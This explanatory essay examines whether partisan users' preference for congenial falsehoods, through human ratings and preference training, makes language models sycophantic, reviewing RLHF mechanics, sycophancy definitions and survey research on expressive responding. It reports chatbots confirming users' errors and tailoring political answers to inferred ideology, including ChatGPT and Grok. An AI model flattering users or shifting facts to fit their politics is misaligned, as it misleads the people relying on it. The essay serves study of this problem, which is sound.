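# User Demand for Agreeable Falsehoods and Its Effect on Language Models Trained on Human Preferences

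## The argument in four steps, and how preference training works

A congenial falsehood is a false claim that suits the political side or prior belief of the person who hears it. Political scientists have long studied why people believe such claims, mostly through surveys in which supporters of rival parties give different answers to the same factual question. Demand for these claims could also affect language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies train them partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people judging political answers may prefer the ones that flatter their side. Whether this happens often enough to change what chatbots tell people is an empirical question.

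Suppose an American Republican asks a chatbot, "Didn't unemployment go up under Barack Obama?", and a Democrat asks the same about Ronald Reagan. Both expect a yes, but unemployment fell under both presidents. Under Obama the rate fell from 7.8 per cent in January 2009, the official figure cited in YouGov's *Our own facts*, to 4.8 per cent in January 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2017). For Reagan, *Beyond the Running Tally* (Bartels, 2002) gives a fall from 7.1 per cent in 1980, the year he was first elected, to 5.5 per cent in 1988. Suppose the chatbot then offers each user two responses, one confirming that unemployment rose and the other explaining that it fell and giving the figures. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the term "mixed pair" for a comparison between a response that agrees with a user's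 false belief and one that corrects it.

The users are invented, but real voters have made the same errors. Public Policy Polling's *Trump Remains Unpopular; Voters Prefer Obama on SCOTUS Pick* (2016) reports that 67 per cent of Trump voters wrongly said unemployment had risen under Obama, while 20 per cent said it had fallen. In a 1988 national survey analysed by Bartels, strong Democrats on average placed the change in unemployment since 1980 between "about the same" and "somewhat worse", while strong Republicans placed it between "somewhat better" and "much better". Strong Democrats were further off on inflation, which more than half said had got worse, though it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 per cent.

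The dates have to be part of the question. When YouGov asked about Obama during his first term, the rate stood at 8.3 per cent, slightly above its level at his inauguration. A Republican who answered "increased a little" at that moment was right, and a chatbot that agreed would have been right too. (More than 60 per cent of Republicans chose "increased a lot".)

### The four premises

The worry about chatbots rests on four claims, each of which depends on the one before:

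1. People reward congenial falsehoods. Given both responses, the two users tend to prefer the one that confirms their error.
2. That reward enters the feedback data on which developers train their models.
3. Training amplifies it, so that the trained model confirms such errors more often than it did before.
4. Deployed models therefore tailor their political answers to the user, facts included. The Republican hears that unemployment rose under Obama, and the Democrat hears that it rose under Reagan.

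People do not reward agreeable falsehoods if the Republican, shown both responses about Obama, picks the correction as readily as a Democrat would. Wrong answers in surveys cannot settle this, because a respondent may say that unemployment rose just to criticize a president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that many partisans know the correct answer or know that they don't know it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested the question more directly, with chatbot users. Participants who talked to a chatbot made more likely to side with them rated it 0.07 points less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later task. These differences are tiny, and the study tested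 only the effect of adding to the flattery the ordinary model already gives, so people may still want that ordinary amount.

Even if users do want flattery, that preference may not show up in the feedback developers collect. Paid raters often judge answers to questions that somebody else wrote, and a rater who has no stake in Obama's record, or who has been told to check facts, may well choose the correction. Researchers could test the claim about feedback data by collecting mixed pairs and seeing which response raters favour. If corrections do at least as well as confirmations, the claim is false. Early evidence already weakens it somewhat. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak tendency to favour agreement in three public datasets, often strongest where the user was right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias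 is worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the responses, as the two users here would.

To test whether training on human judgements amplifies a model's tendency to confirm users' errors, researchers would ask the model the same misguided questions before and after training and count how often it confirms the error. An unchanged or lower count would refute the premise that training amplifies this tendency. The count could fall, since Shapira and colleagues derive conditions under which training pushes the model towards correction.

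A model is not tailoring its answers if it answers a factual question the same way whatever information it has about the user's politics. Timoneda (2026) tested for this in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, using scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the ideology they could infer from the conversation.

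The "therefore" in the fourth premise needs its own evidence, because a model might tailor its answers for reasons other than human raters' preferences. The cause might be patterns in the text it first learned from, or instructions about political questions that its developer puts before every conversation. Timoneda points out that developers disclose only part of the process that shapes a model's answers, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

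### How preference training works

A language model is first trained to predict text. In Timoneda's example, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers then train it on questions paired with good answers until it replies "Paris". This teaches the model to answer, but teaches it little about which of many possible answers people prefer. Few developers could write down a rule for a good answer, but almost anyone can choose between two answers, so preference training uses those choices. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to problems like this one, where the goal is hard to specify.

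Preference training starts by sampling several responses from the model to the same prompt, between four and nine in the procedure that Timoneda describes. Human annotators then rank them from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The set of rankings for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, covered 33,000 prompts. Other collections record only which of two responses a person chose, such as the votes that the public website Chatbot Arena gathers from its visitors. These rankings and votes are called preference data.

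Developers cannot ask a person about every response the model will ever write, so they train a second model to predict the verdict. This reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the chance that response A beats response B the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

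P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the response that tells the Republican user that unemployment rose, and 0.8 to the correction. The difference is 0.4, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60, that a rater will choose the false response. Equal rewards would give a probability of 0.5. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between them.

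In practice, developers know which responses raters chose and have to infer the rewards. The reward model starts with arbitrary scores. For each recorded comparison, the formula uses those scores to calculate the probability of the rater's choice. The fitting procedure then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as it can, by minimising the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If 60 of 100 raters preferred the confirmation, the best fit is a reward difference of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. The calculation has no separate measure of truth, so a correction gets a higher reward only to the extent that raters chose corrections.

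Real datasets seldom hold a hundred verdicts on one pair of responses, so the reward model has to combine what it learns from similar comparisons. Suppose the two users each rate their own pair and pick the flattering response. One choice criticizes a Democratic president and the other a Republican one, so the data favor neither party, but both winning responses agree with the person who asked. Shapira and colleagues stress that a reward model can learn that agreement is good from data that cover both sides of an issue. A developer who checked the feedback only for left or right bias would miss this.

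Then comes the optimisation of the language model itself. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model slightly so that high-scoring responses become likelier and low-scoring ones rarer. This repeats over many prompts with no person in the loop. Pushed too far, though, the model finds responses that score well and that people would not in fact like, because the reward is only an estimate of human judgement. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training maximises

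average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models would respond to the same prompt. It is zero when their responses are equally likely. The number β sets the pressure: a small β keeps the model near its starting point, and a large one lets it chase reward.

This recipe has changed since it made ChatGPT possible. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, and some use another language model for part of the judging. But reward models are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, used no newly collected human judgements. It took prompts from an older preference dataset and scored the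 responses with another developer's reward model. It also warns that the scores are noisy, so a higher score does not always mean a better response. If a borrowed reward model favours agreement, a language model trained on its scores can learn the same bias, even if the language model's developers collected no human judgements themselves.

### When agreement counts as sycophancy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with the user where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreement that the evidence supports does not count, even if it pleases the user. For example, unemployment fell under Reagan, so a chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with a Democrat who believes it rose, but not if it agrees with a Republican who believes it fell.

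In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) turn a similar idea into a test. A response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief or a leading question; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift reduces its accuracy, scrutiny or completeness. A chatbot that tells the Republican it is easy to see why those years felt bad, and then gives the falling figures, is kind but not sycophantic. A chatbot that changes its answer because the user produced better evidence is not sycophantic either.

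A model that tells every user, regardless of party, that unemployment rose under Obama is wrong, but it doesn't meet the middle condition because its answer doesn't shift with the user's cue. To detect a shift, researchers have to ask the same question with and without the cue and compare the answers. Shapira and colleagues use a simpler measure in their mathematics: the average probability that a model endorses the user's stance on prompts where that stance is false. This measure is precise, but it misses some of the behavior Li and colleagues want to catch. For example, a reply to the Republican that dwells on how many families struggled under Obama and never mentions the unemployment rate may contain no false sentence, yet it leaves the user's error uncorrected.

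Such definitions require judgement about each claim, so different judges might reach different verdicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automated grader that assesses first the user's claim and then the response, and it matched the human majority on 275 of 299 responses. The humans were three of the paper's authors, who had talked through their disagreements before settling their labels, so people outside the project would probably agree less.

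### Facts, contested views and tastes

Whether agreement counts as a failure also depends on the kind of claim. Timoneda's audit covered topics including climate change, abortion and pineapple on pizza, and agreement means something different for each.

Whether unemployment fell between two dates can be checked against records. If the user is wrong about it and the model agrees, the answer is misleading, and that one answer is enough to show the fault.

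Political tailoring means changing the content of a political answer according to the user's known or inferred politics. A chatbot does this if it defends abortion rights to liberals and argues against them to conservatives, which leaves both with the impression that the better arguments are on their side. It can do so without making a single false statement, because whether abortion should be legal is not a factual question that statistics could settle. Any fault appears only when one compares the answers given to different users. A model that gives everyone the same one-sided answer is not tailoring, though it may be biased in the ordinary sense.

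Pizza toppings are a matter of taste, so a chatbot does no harm by agreeing with a user who likes pineapple. All six systems in Timoneda's audit agreed with users about toppings, but five of the six did not give in to any user on climate change. Averaging the two topics would have hidden this difference and suggested that the systems had a moderate tendency to give in to users.

Ordinary political talk mixes factual, contested and value-based claims. A Democrat who learns that unemployment fell under Reagan may reply that Reagan's policies had nothing to do with it. The fall is a fact, but economists disagree about its cause. How much unemployment a country should accept to bring down inflation is partly a question of values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label contested and value-based claims separately from claims that the evidence refutes. A good response would keep to the figures and explain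 the dispute over their cause, even if that means agreeing with part of what the Democrat says.

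## Survey answers that people may not believe

Political polls record many false answers, but respondents face no penalty for a wrong answer, and some give one without believing it. Polls are therefore evidence of a demand for agreeable falsehoods only to the extent that researchers can work out why people answered as they did.

### One answer, several reasons

Suppose a survey asks whether unemployment was higher or lower in January 2017 than in January 2009, and a Republican answers "higher". The respondent may sincerely believe it, perhaps because friends lost their jobs in those years. Or they may know that unemployment fell but say "higher" anyway, because "lower" would sound like praise for Obama. In the second case, the respondent is giving an answer to show support for their side rather than to report their belief, which is called expressive responding or, by some political scientists,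 cheerleading.

Another Republican may not know what happened to unemployment, but remember a local factory that closed and guess "higher" without thinking further. Political scientists call this congenial inference, which means guessing the answer that favours one's side when one does not know the truth. Bullock and Lenz (2019) point out in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* that such a guess can be honest. Someone who wants to be right but knows only that Obama was a Democrat may have nothing to go on except a low opinion of how Democrats run the economy.

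Some people say "higher" for reasons that have little to do with party. Trolls answer to amuse themselves or annoy the pollster, and might just as readily say that unemployment reached 90 per cent. Other people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, including both that unemployment rose under Obama and that it fell. Researchers can catch this habit by reversing the statement for half the sample, or by making everyone choose between two opposite statements.

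A chatbot developer who saw only the word "higher" could not tell these people apart. The sincere believer will probably like a response that confirms the error. The guesser might be glad to see the real figures. The expressive respondent already knows the figures and may still enjoy hearing the party line. The answers of the troll and the habitual agreer are not evidence of what they would want from a chatbot.

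Partisan gaps on factual questions are also typically smaller than those in the most quoted polls. Bullock and Lenz cite an analysis of the factual questions about recent conditions in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, for presidential election years from 1988 to 2008. The median difference between the average answers of Democrats and Republicans was 12 per cent.

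### What payment can show

The most common way to separate belief from display is an accuracy incentive, a payment or other reward for a correct answer. Bullock and colleagues set out the logic in a small mathematical model. Respondents get some satisfaction from giving an answer that is probably true, and some extra satisfaction, c, from giving the answer that favours their party. Let p be the probability that a Republican attaches to "higher". Without payment, the two answers are worth

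"higher": p + c

"lower": 1 − p

so the Republican says "higher" whenever c is at least 1 − 2p. A payment of I for a correct answer multiplies the value of being right by 1 + I, which raises that threshold to (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

Suppose a Republican is 80 per cent sure that unemployment fell, so that p is 0.2. Without payment, this person says "higher" if c is at least 0.6. If I is 1, c has to be at least 1.2. With a c of 0.9, this person would therefore say "higher" without payment and "lower" with it. For someone who thinks the two answers equally likely, the threshold is zero whatever the payment, because switching to "lower" would not improve the chance of winning. Even a slight enjoyment of criticising Obama is then enough for this person to say "higher".

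A partisan gap can therefore remain when people are paid for correct answers, even if nobody sincerely holds a false belief. Bullock and colleagues also paid for "don't know" answers, so that people who knew they didn't know had a reason to say so. In their example of the model, I is 1 and a "don't know" is worth 1.25 in total. Answering "higher" is worth 1 + c to the undecided Republican, who therefore says "don't know" unless c is above 0.25.

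They ran two experiments. The first, in October 2008, included 419 Democrats and Republicans from a national internet survey. Respondents had 20 seconds for each question, to discourage them from looking up the answers. Half of the sample earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer, and the researchers valued each entry at about 17 cents. The researchers scored answers from 0 for the most Republican to 1 for the most Democratic. The average partisan gap was 0.118 among unpaid respondents and 0.053, or 55 per cent smaller, among those with a chance at the prize.

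For the second experiment, in 2012, they recruited 795 partisans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The partisan gap was 0.145 without accuracy payments, 0.058 when correct answers earned between 10 cents and a dollar, and 0.028 when "don't know" also earned a fraction of that amount. On a question about how much unemployment had changed under George W. Bush, these gaps amount to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points respectively. When "don't know" earned money, respondents chose it for 48 per cent of answers. Bullock and Lenz report that they chose it for 15 per cent when the researchers offered the option without paying for it.

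Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, reached a similar result in nationally representative surveys from 2004 and 2008. They asked about topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas, and offered some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They counted errors that favoured the respondent's party and errors that favoured the other party. Without payment, the shares were 39.6 and 28.1 per cent, a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points.

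Both teams therefore found that small payments removed about half of the gap, but they could not establish how. Payment gives people a reason to report what they already know, which would reduce expressive responding. It also gives them a reason to think harder and more fairly, which would reduce congenial inference. Bullock and Lenz, one of whom had worked on the 2008 and 2012 experiments, concede that a smaller gap does not show which of these effects produced it.

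If partisans were hiding what they knew, they should get more questions right when paid for correct answers. Across the two surveys by Prior and colleagues, payment raised the share of correct answers from 32.3 to 36.5 per cent, but in the 2008 survey alone the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Malka and Adelman note in *Expressive Survey Responding*, their critical review of this research, that Bullock and colleagues found no increase in accuracy. These results count against the idea that most partisans know the facts and conceal them. But Prior and colleagues also found that payment made the most difference among people who knew a lot about politics. These people were the most biased without an incentive, and their extra bias disappeared when they had one. This suggests that at least some well-informed partisans held back what they knew or could have worked out.

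Malka and Adelman point out that paying for "don't know" may attract people who would otherwise have given an honest best guess based on party reputation. Since the researchers placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, each such switch shrinks the partisan gap without showing that anyone was insincere. In a follow-up, Bullock and colleagues asked only how unemployment had changed during Obama's first term. The gap was 36.6 per cent of the scale without payment, 23.4 per cent with payment for correct answers and 14.4 per cent when "don't know" also earned money. But they left "don't know" answers out of the unpaid group's average and counted them as neutral in the group paid for them, which exaggerates the last drop.

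### Honesty appeals and other outlets

If people give careless or showy answers because nobody has asked them to be serious, asking might be enough to change their answers. In their 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues told a third of respondents, in red type, that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could. The bias was 3.4 points in this group, compared with 3.8 among paid respondents and 9.9 among those who were neither paid nor asked to be accurate.

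The breakdown of the answers makes it less likely that the appeal got respondents to reveal what they already believed. The share of correct answers was almost unchanged, at 33.5 per cent with the appeal and 33.2 without it, while the share of errors that favoured the other party rose from 28.4 to 31.6 per cent. Respondents seem to have realised that their guesses leaned one way and adjusted them without knowing the correct answers. This fits congenial inference better than expressive responding.

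The appeal does not work reliably either. Bullock and colleagues found no clear effect from a similar message, and neither did the political scientist Adam Berinsky in two studies that Bullock and Lenz review. When Prior and colleagues named President Bush in their questions, the estimated effects of both money and appeals fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause.

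In response substitution, people use a factual question to express an attitude that the survey gives them no other chance to express. If some people do this, letting them express the attitude elsewhere should make their factual answers more candid. Omer Yair and Gregory Huber tested this with ratings of how attractive a person looked, where partisans might give lower ratings to a supporter of the other party. Malka and Adelman report that Democrats did so, and that their bias halved when they could state their political feelings separately. Republicans showed no such bias in the first place. Few people care deeply about a stranger's looks, so the result may not apply to claims that matter to them.

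In February 2022, 1,496 Republicans took part in an experiment on false claims, including that Trump had won the 2020 presidential election and that rigged machines had switched votes. For each topic they chose between a true statement, a false one and "not sure", which guards against the habit of agreeing with everything. Some first promised to answer honestly, which made no difference. Others first gave their opinions of Trump and the coronavirus, and this method backfired. They scored 0.23 points higher on a five-point count of false claims about the election and the COVID-19 vaccine than people who went straight to the questions. They were also about 8.6 percentage points more likely to blame the January 6th riot on Antifa, a loose left-wing movement.

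One explanation is that Republicans believed these claims, so there was no insincerity to remove. But the opening questions may also have made them feel more partisan. People randomly assigned to answer those questions were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Trump. If so, the method cannot measure how much partisan loyalty was already distorting the answers.

### Answers that anyone can see

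Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks designed a survey question that people could not get wrong through ignorance. Just after Trump's inauguration in January 2017, while his administration was disputing reports of a small crowd, they showed people two photographs, labelled only A and B, and asked which had more people in it. One showed Trump's inauguration and the other showed Obama's in 2009, which had plainly drawn a far larger crowd. According to Malka and Adelman, 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the photograph with fewer people, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of people who had not voted.

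Congenial inference seems unlikely to explain this result, because respondents did not have to search their memories or guess. Carelessness and random trolling should have affected all three groups, and the low figures for Clinton voters and non-voters suggest that these two causes account for only two or three points. The remaining 12 or 13 points are the best available estimate of pure expressive responding, though only for one question at one heated moment. The gap was 25 points among people with a college education and 9 among those without one. Educated Trump voters were presumably more likely to recognise the pictures and see what was at stake.

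Ross and Levy repeated the test in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists theirs as successful but with a smaller effect, in the entry *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* They ran it more than two years after the original and, unlike Schaffner and Luks, registered their plan in advance, according to the conference poster *Do people lie about their beliefs to express support for their in-group?* The test cannot show whether Democrats would do the same, a limitation that PsyPost (2024), a psychology news site, also notes. In the original 2017 test, 85 per cent of Trump voters did not pick the wrong photograph.

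In October 2012, a month before Obama stood for re-election, the government announced a large drop in the unemployment rate. Schaffner and Cameron Roche found that Republicans then became more likely to say that unemployment had risen. Bullock and Lenz think expressive responding is the likelier explanation, since people had just heard the answer and the election gave Republicans a reason to deny it. They allow that the good news might instead have made Republicans think of bad news that outweighed it.

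Berinsky looked for expressive responding in the false rumour that Obama is a Muslim, and found little. When he asked directly, 44 per cent of Republicans endorsed the rumour. When he let people finish the survey five minutes early if they did not endorse it, 42 per cent still did. He also ran a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Some respondents see a list of statements, others see the same list with the rumour added, and everyone reports only how many statements they believe. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who believe the rumour, so averages of 1.50 and 1.87, for example, would mean about 37 per cent. Berinsky's estimate for Republicans was 37 per cent, which leaves 7 per cent who endorsed the rumour openly without believing it.

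That figure might be too low. Bullock and Lenz warn that anonymity gives people only a weak reason to be candid, and that estimates from lists are often imprecise. Some respondents might also believe the rumour but admit it only in private, which would cancel out others who claim to believe it only in public. Still, people gave up partisan answers to the unemployment questions for a few cents, while reported belief in a well-known rumour about a president barely changed.

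### Disputed claims and recent results

The subject of the questions may explain much of that contrast. The experiments that made payment look so effective mostly covered statistics that few people argue about. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar chose more contested topics, including the scientific consensus on global warming and the claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Malka and Adelman report that most of the partisan gaps on these questions were between 30 and 50 points, and that payment reduced them by about a third on average. In a later study on COVID-19, payments of 25 cents or a dollar did not narrow the gaps at all.

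Some evidence suggests that Democrats and Republicans sincerely disagreed about the pandemic. In April 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked people to forecast that month's COVID-19 cases. Democrats predicted more cases than Republicans, and paying for accuracy did not reduce the difference. Behaviour outside the survey gave independent support. Mobile phone location data showed less social distancing in counties that voted Republican, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between the places. Spending matches survey answers less clearly. Bullock and Lenz describe a finding that people spend more after their party wins an election, which would suggest that they believe their own optimistic forecasts, but a later analysis traced it mainly to odd data from one state in one year.

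Two experiments around Trump's return to office in 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions about partisan views of the economy. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes one by the political scientist Matthew Graham. In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,500 Americans to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published. Some were offered $2 for a correct forecast. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and by 0.38 with it, and the change in that gap could easily be due to chance.

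People who could earn the bonus took longer and looked up more information, so they cannot have ignored it. But when Graham asked respondents to write down their thoughts before forecasting, those who could earn the bonus wrote thoughts that were no more balanced than the others'. These results fit sincere disagreement better than pretence.

In the preliminary paper *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) argue that most of the partisan disagreement about future inflation is cheap talk. They surveyed about a thousand Americans in September 2024 and about a thousand in March 2025, roughly half of whom had also taken the first survey. A year after each survey, some participants would receive a fixed $4, and others would receive up to $10 depending on how accurate their inflation forecast was. They measured how far one party's forecasts would have to move, on average, to match the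 full distribution of the other's. Paying for accuracy cut that distance from 8.6 to 2.2 percentage points (75 per cent) before the election and from 18.2 to 6.1 (66 per cent) after the inauguration. It had the most effect on supporters of the party out of power.

Extreme forecasts account for much of those percentages. In March 2025, Democrats who were not offered payment for accuracy predicted inflation of 14.9 per cent on average, but their median prediction was 5 per cent. The Republican median was 1.8. With payment, the medians were 4 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans, so the gap between typical partisans shrank from 3.2 to 2 points, a much smaller change than the headline figure. Someone who answers 50 per cent may be protesting against the president or may be careless, and payment would discourage both.

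This may account for part of the disagreement with Graham, who ran his survey only weeks later. When he sorted forecasts into better, the same or worse, which removes the influence of extreme numbers, payment did not change the partisan gap. Perhaps payment makes people give more moderate numbers without changing the direction of their forecasts.

Neither experiment is an outlier. Graham told Dolan that about 40 per cent of the published estimates in this field show no clear effect. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* reports the result of his review of two decades of the research. A quarter is well below the half or more that the early payment experiments suggested, and it is an average over very different questions, so the share for a particular claim could be close to zero, as with COVID-19, or much larger.

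### Would paid answers be the real ones?

Even when payment changes answers, Malka and Adelman doubt that it reveals what people believe. Paid respondents may give the answer they expect the researcher to count as correct. A Republican who believes the government falsified the unemployment figures could still answer "lower" to collect a dollar.

Bullock and Lenz had already answered a version of this objection. If Republicans were saying what they thought liberal professors wanted to hear, payment should reduce the partisan gap most on questions where the truth favours Democrats. Among the questions with a clear partisan slant in the experiments by Bullock and colleagues, payment reduced the gap by 7 points where the truth favoured Democrats and by 12 where it favoured Republicans. This is a good reply to the suspicion that people try to please liberal researchers, but a weaker one to the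 worry that people of either party repeat official figures they distrust. Malka and Adelman note that it does not rule out the objection for the single question about Obama's first term.

Their deeper objection is that even when people change their answers, not much else changes. In their view, people often use factual claims to defend a loyalty, and when one claim fails, they turn to another. They cite experiments by Martin Bisgaard in which partisans accepted unwelcome economic news and then revised their view of whether the president was responsible for it. A Democrat does the same thing by conceding that unemployment fell under Reagan but insisting that Reagan's policies had nothing to do with it. In other research they cite, people correctly read an unwelcome table of figures but then dismissed the evidence as not credible.

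If that is right, an unpaid answer may be more useful than a paid one, because it reflects the loyalty that guides behaviour elsewhere. In their 2008 experiment, Bullock and colleagues compared people's factual answers with how they planned to vote. A typical shift towards Democratic-leaning answers went with a 22-point higher chance of supporting Obama among unpaid respondents, and a 13-point higher chance among paid respondents. Bullock and colleagues conclude that cheerleading makes factual beliefs look more important to voting than they are. From the same result, Malka and Adelman conclude that payment removed the part of the answer that best reveals how people will vote.

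Prior and colleagues argue that the difference still matters because a person who can recognise an unwelcome fact, even one they usually ignore, is still open to correction. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who know they are ignorant may be easier to inform. These are reasonable hopes, but the payment experiments do not test them, and Bisgaard's results suggest that people can accept a correction without changing sides.

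If partisans value claims that favor their side because they are useful in arguments, they could reward a chatbot for supplying such claims whether or not they believe them. Proof that they answered a survey insincerely would therefore not show that they don't want these claims. But if one such claim is as useful to them as another, they might also tolerate a correction about unemployment from a chatbot that left them some other way to defend their side.

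### From unpaid respondents to unpaid raters

A chatbot user choosing between two responses is much like an unpaid survey respondent. A Republican loses no money by choosing the response that says unemployment rose under Obama. In the model by Bullock and colleagues, the payment for a correct answer (I) is zero for both the user and the respondent, so even a slight preference for the party line can determine which answer they choose. The economist Bryan Caplan argued similarly in a 2013 Econlib post that real voters resemble the unpaid respondents, since a single vote hardly ever changes an election's result.

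An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews suggests that people give more partisan answers when each answer has less influence on the outcome. They paid people for correct answers to political questions. Some people answered alone, and others voted in groups that were paid only if a majority was right. Malka and Adelman report that the partisan gap was about 5 points among those who answered alone and 13 among those who voted. A single rating among the many thousands that train a reward model has even less influence than a vote in a small group.

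The topic being rated may make the problem worse. Using daily data from the polling firm Gallup, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found that partisanship affects answers about society as a whole more than answers about people's own finances. A question about national unemployment is about society as a whole, and the user in the example has already mentioned Obama, much as Prior and colleagues mentioned Bush.

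Other features of the situation have the opposite effect. A survey respondent must come up with an answer, but someone rating a mixed pair can see the correction and its figures on the screen, which might settle the question for a person who was only guessing. In this respect a mixed pair resembles the two inauguration photographs, where most Trump voters picked the right one, although people can distrust a chatbot's figures more easily than their own eyes. Another difference is that survey researchers ask what is true, while developers usually ask which response is better, so a rater may choose the false one because it is shorter or friendlier. Paid raters may also lose work if they ignore an instruction to check facts.

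The survey experiments make it plausible that unpaid ratings contain some partisan cheering and a good deal of partisan guesswork, but they did not measure either in ratings. A direct test would ask partisans to choose between a response containing a falsehood that suits their party and one that corrects it, and would pay a random half of the participants for accuracy. If the paid half chose corrections more often, that would be direct evidence that low stakes distort ratings as well as survey answers.

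## Why partisans share false news

People share false news stories for many reasons, and believing them is only one. This complicates using shares as evidence of demand, though they seem like better evidence than false survey answers because people choose to post and their friends can see that they did.

### Believing, sharing and approving

Three Republicans might respond differently to a false headline that unemployment soared under Obama. One believes it and would tell a researcher that it is accurate. Another shares it without considering whether it is true, because friends will enjoy it. A third knows that unemployment fell but still approves of a politician who says it rose, because the politician seems to understand how hard those years were. Sharing a story is therefore weak evidence of believing it, and clicking on it is even weaker evidence, since people also open stories that shock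 or puzzle them.

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, compared what people believe with what they would share. They showed about a thousand Americans on Mechanical Turk 36 headlines from social media. Half were true and half false, and each half had equal numbers of headlines favorable to Democrats and to Republicans. They randomly assigned some participants to judge whether each headline was accurate and the others to say whether they would consider sharing it.

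Participants who judged accuracy rated true headlines accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, while a headline's fit with their politics made a difference of only 10.1 points. Among participants asked what they would share, truth made a difference of 5.9 points and political fit made a difference of 19.3. One false headline claimed that police had arrested more than 500 members of a migrant caravan with suicide vests. Only 15.7 per cent of Republicans called it accurate, but 51.1 per cent would have considered sharing it. PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility* describes four other experiments in which people could also tell true headlines from false ones but ignored the difference when deciding what to share.

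### Inattention to accuracy

Pennycook and colleagues think that people care about accuracy but that social media draws their attention to other things. In simplified form, the value a person sees in sharing a story is

a × accuracy + b × political fit + c × expected approval

where a, b and c are the weights the person gives to each consideration. Only the considerations that come to mind count. Someone scrolling quickly may never ask whether a story is true, in which case the first term drops out, however large a is.

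The same formula can express the rival explanations. If partisan motive is the main cause, b is large compared with a, and people share congenial falsehoods even while thinking about accuracy. If social reward is the main cause, c is large, and sharing should depend on who is watching. If inattention is the main cause, a simple reminder about accuracy should change what people share, because it draws their attention back to something they already value.

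Pennycook and colleagues tested that prediction by asking some participants to rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline before the sharing task. In two experiments, with 727 and 780 people, this lowered willingness to share false headlines by nearly 6 per cent of the scale and did not affect willingness to share true ones. In a third experiment, with 1,268 people, one group rated how funny a headline was instead, which did not change their willingness to share. Rating accuracy also did not change how much people said they valued accurate sharing, which suggests that it shifted their attention to accuracy rather than changing their values.

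The researchers then estimated how much different causes contributed to the sharing of false headlines. In an experiment with 710 people, one group rated each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. This eliminated 51.2 per cent of the sharing of false headlines, relative to a group that made no ratings, and the researchers attributed that part to inattention. Another 33.1 per cent involved headlines that people wrongly thought were accurate. The remaining 15.8 per cent involved headlines that people were willing to share even though they had just rated them inaccurate, which is the clearest sign that they preferred something other than truth.

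That last figure may be too low. It is awkward to tell a researcher that you would share a story seconds after calling it false, and people who held back for that reason would count as inattentive. Others may have called a headline accurate because they wanted to share it. The experiment therefore shows that making people judge accuracy stops much of the sharing of false news, but it is weaker evidence of why they share it.

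The team also ran a test on Twitter with 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. A private message asked each user to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. Among users who would have tweeted that day anyway, the average quality of the news sources they shared rose by 4.8 per cent over the next 24 hours. The starting score was 0.34 on a scale where Fox News scores 0.39 and the New York Times 0.93, so the typical feed hardly changed. The improvement came only from retweets without added comments, which take little thought.

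### Repeated tests of accuracy prompts

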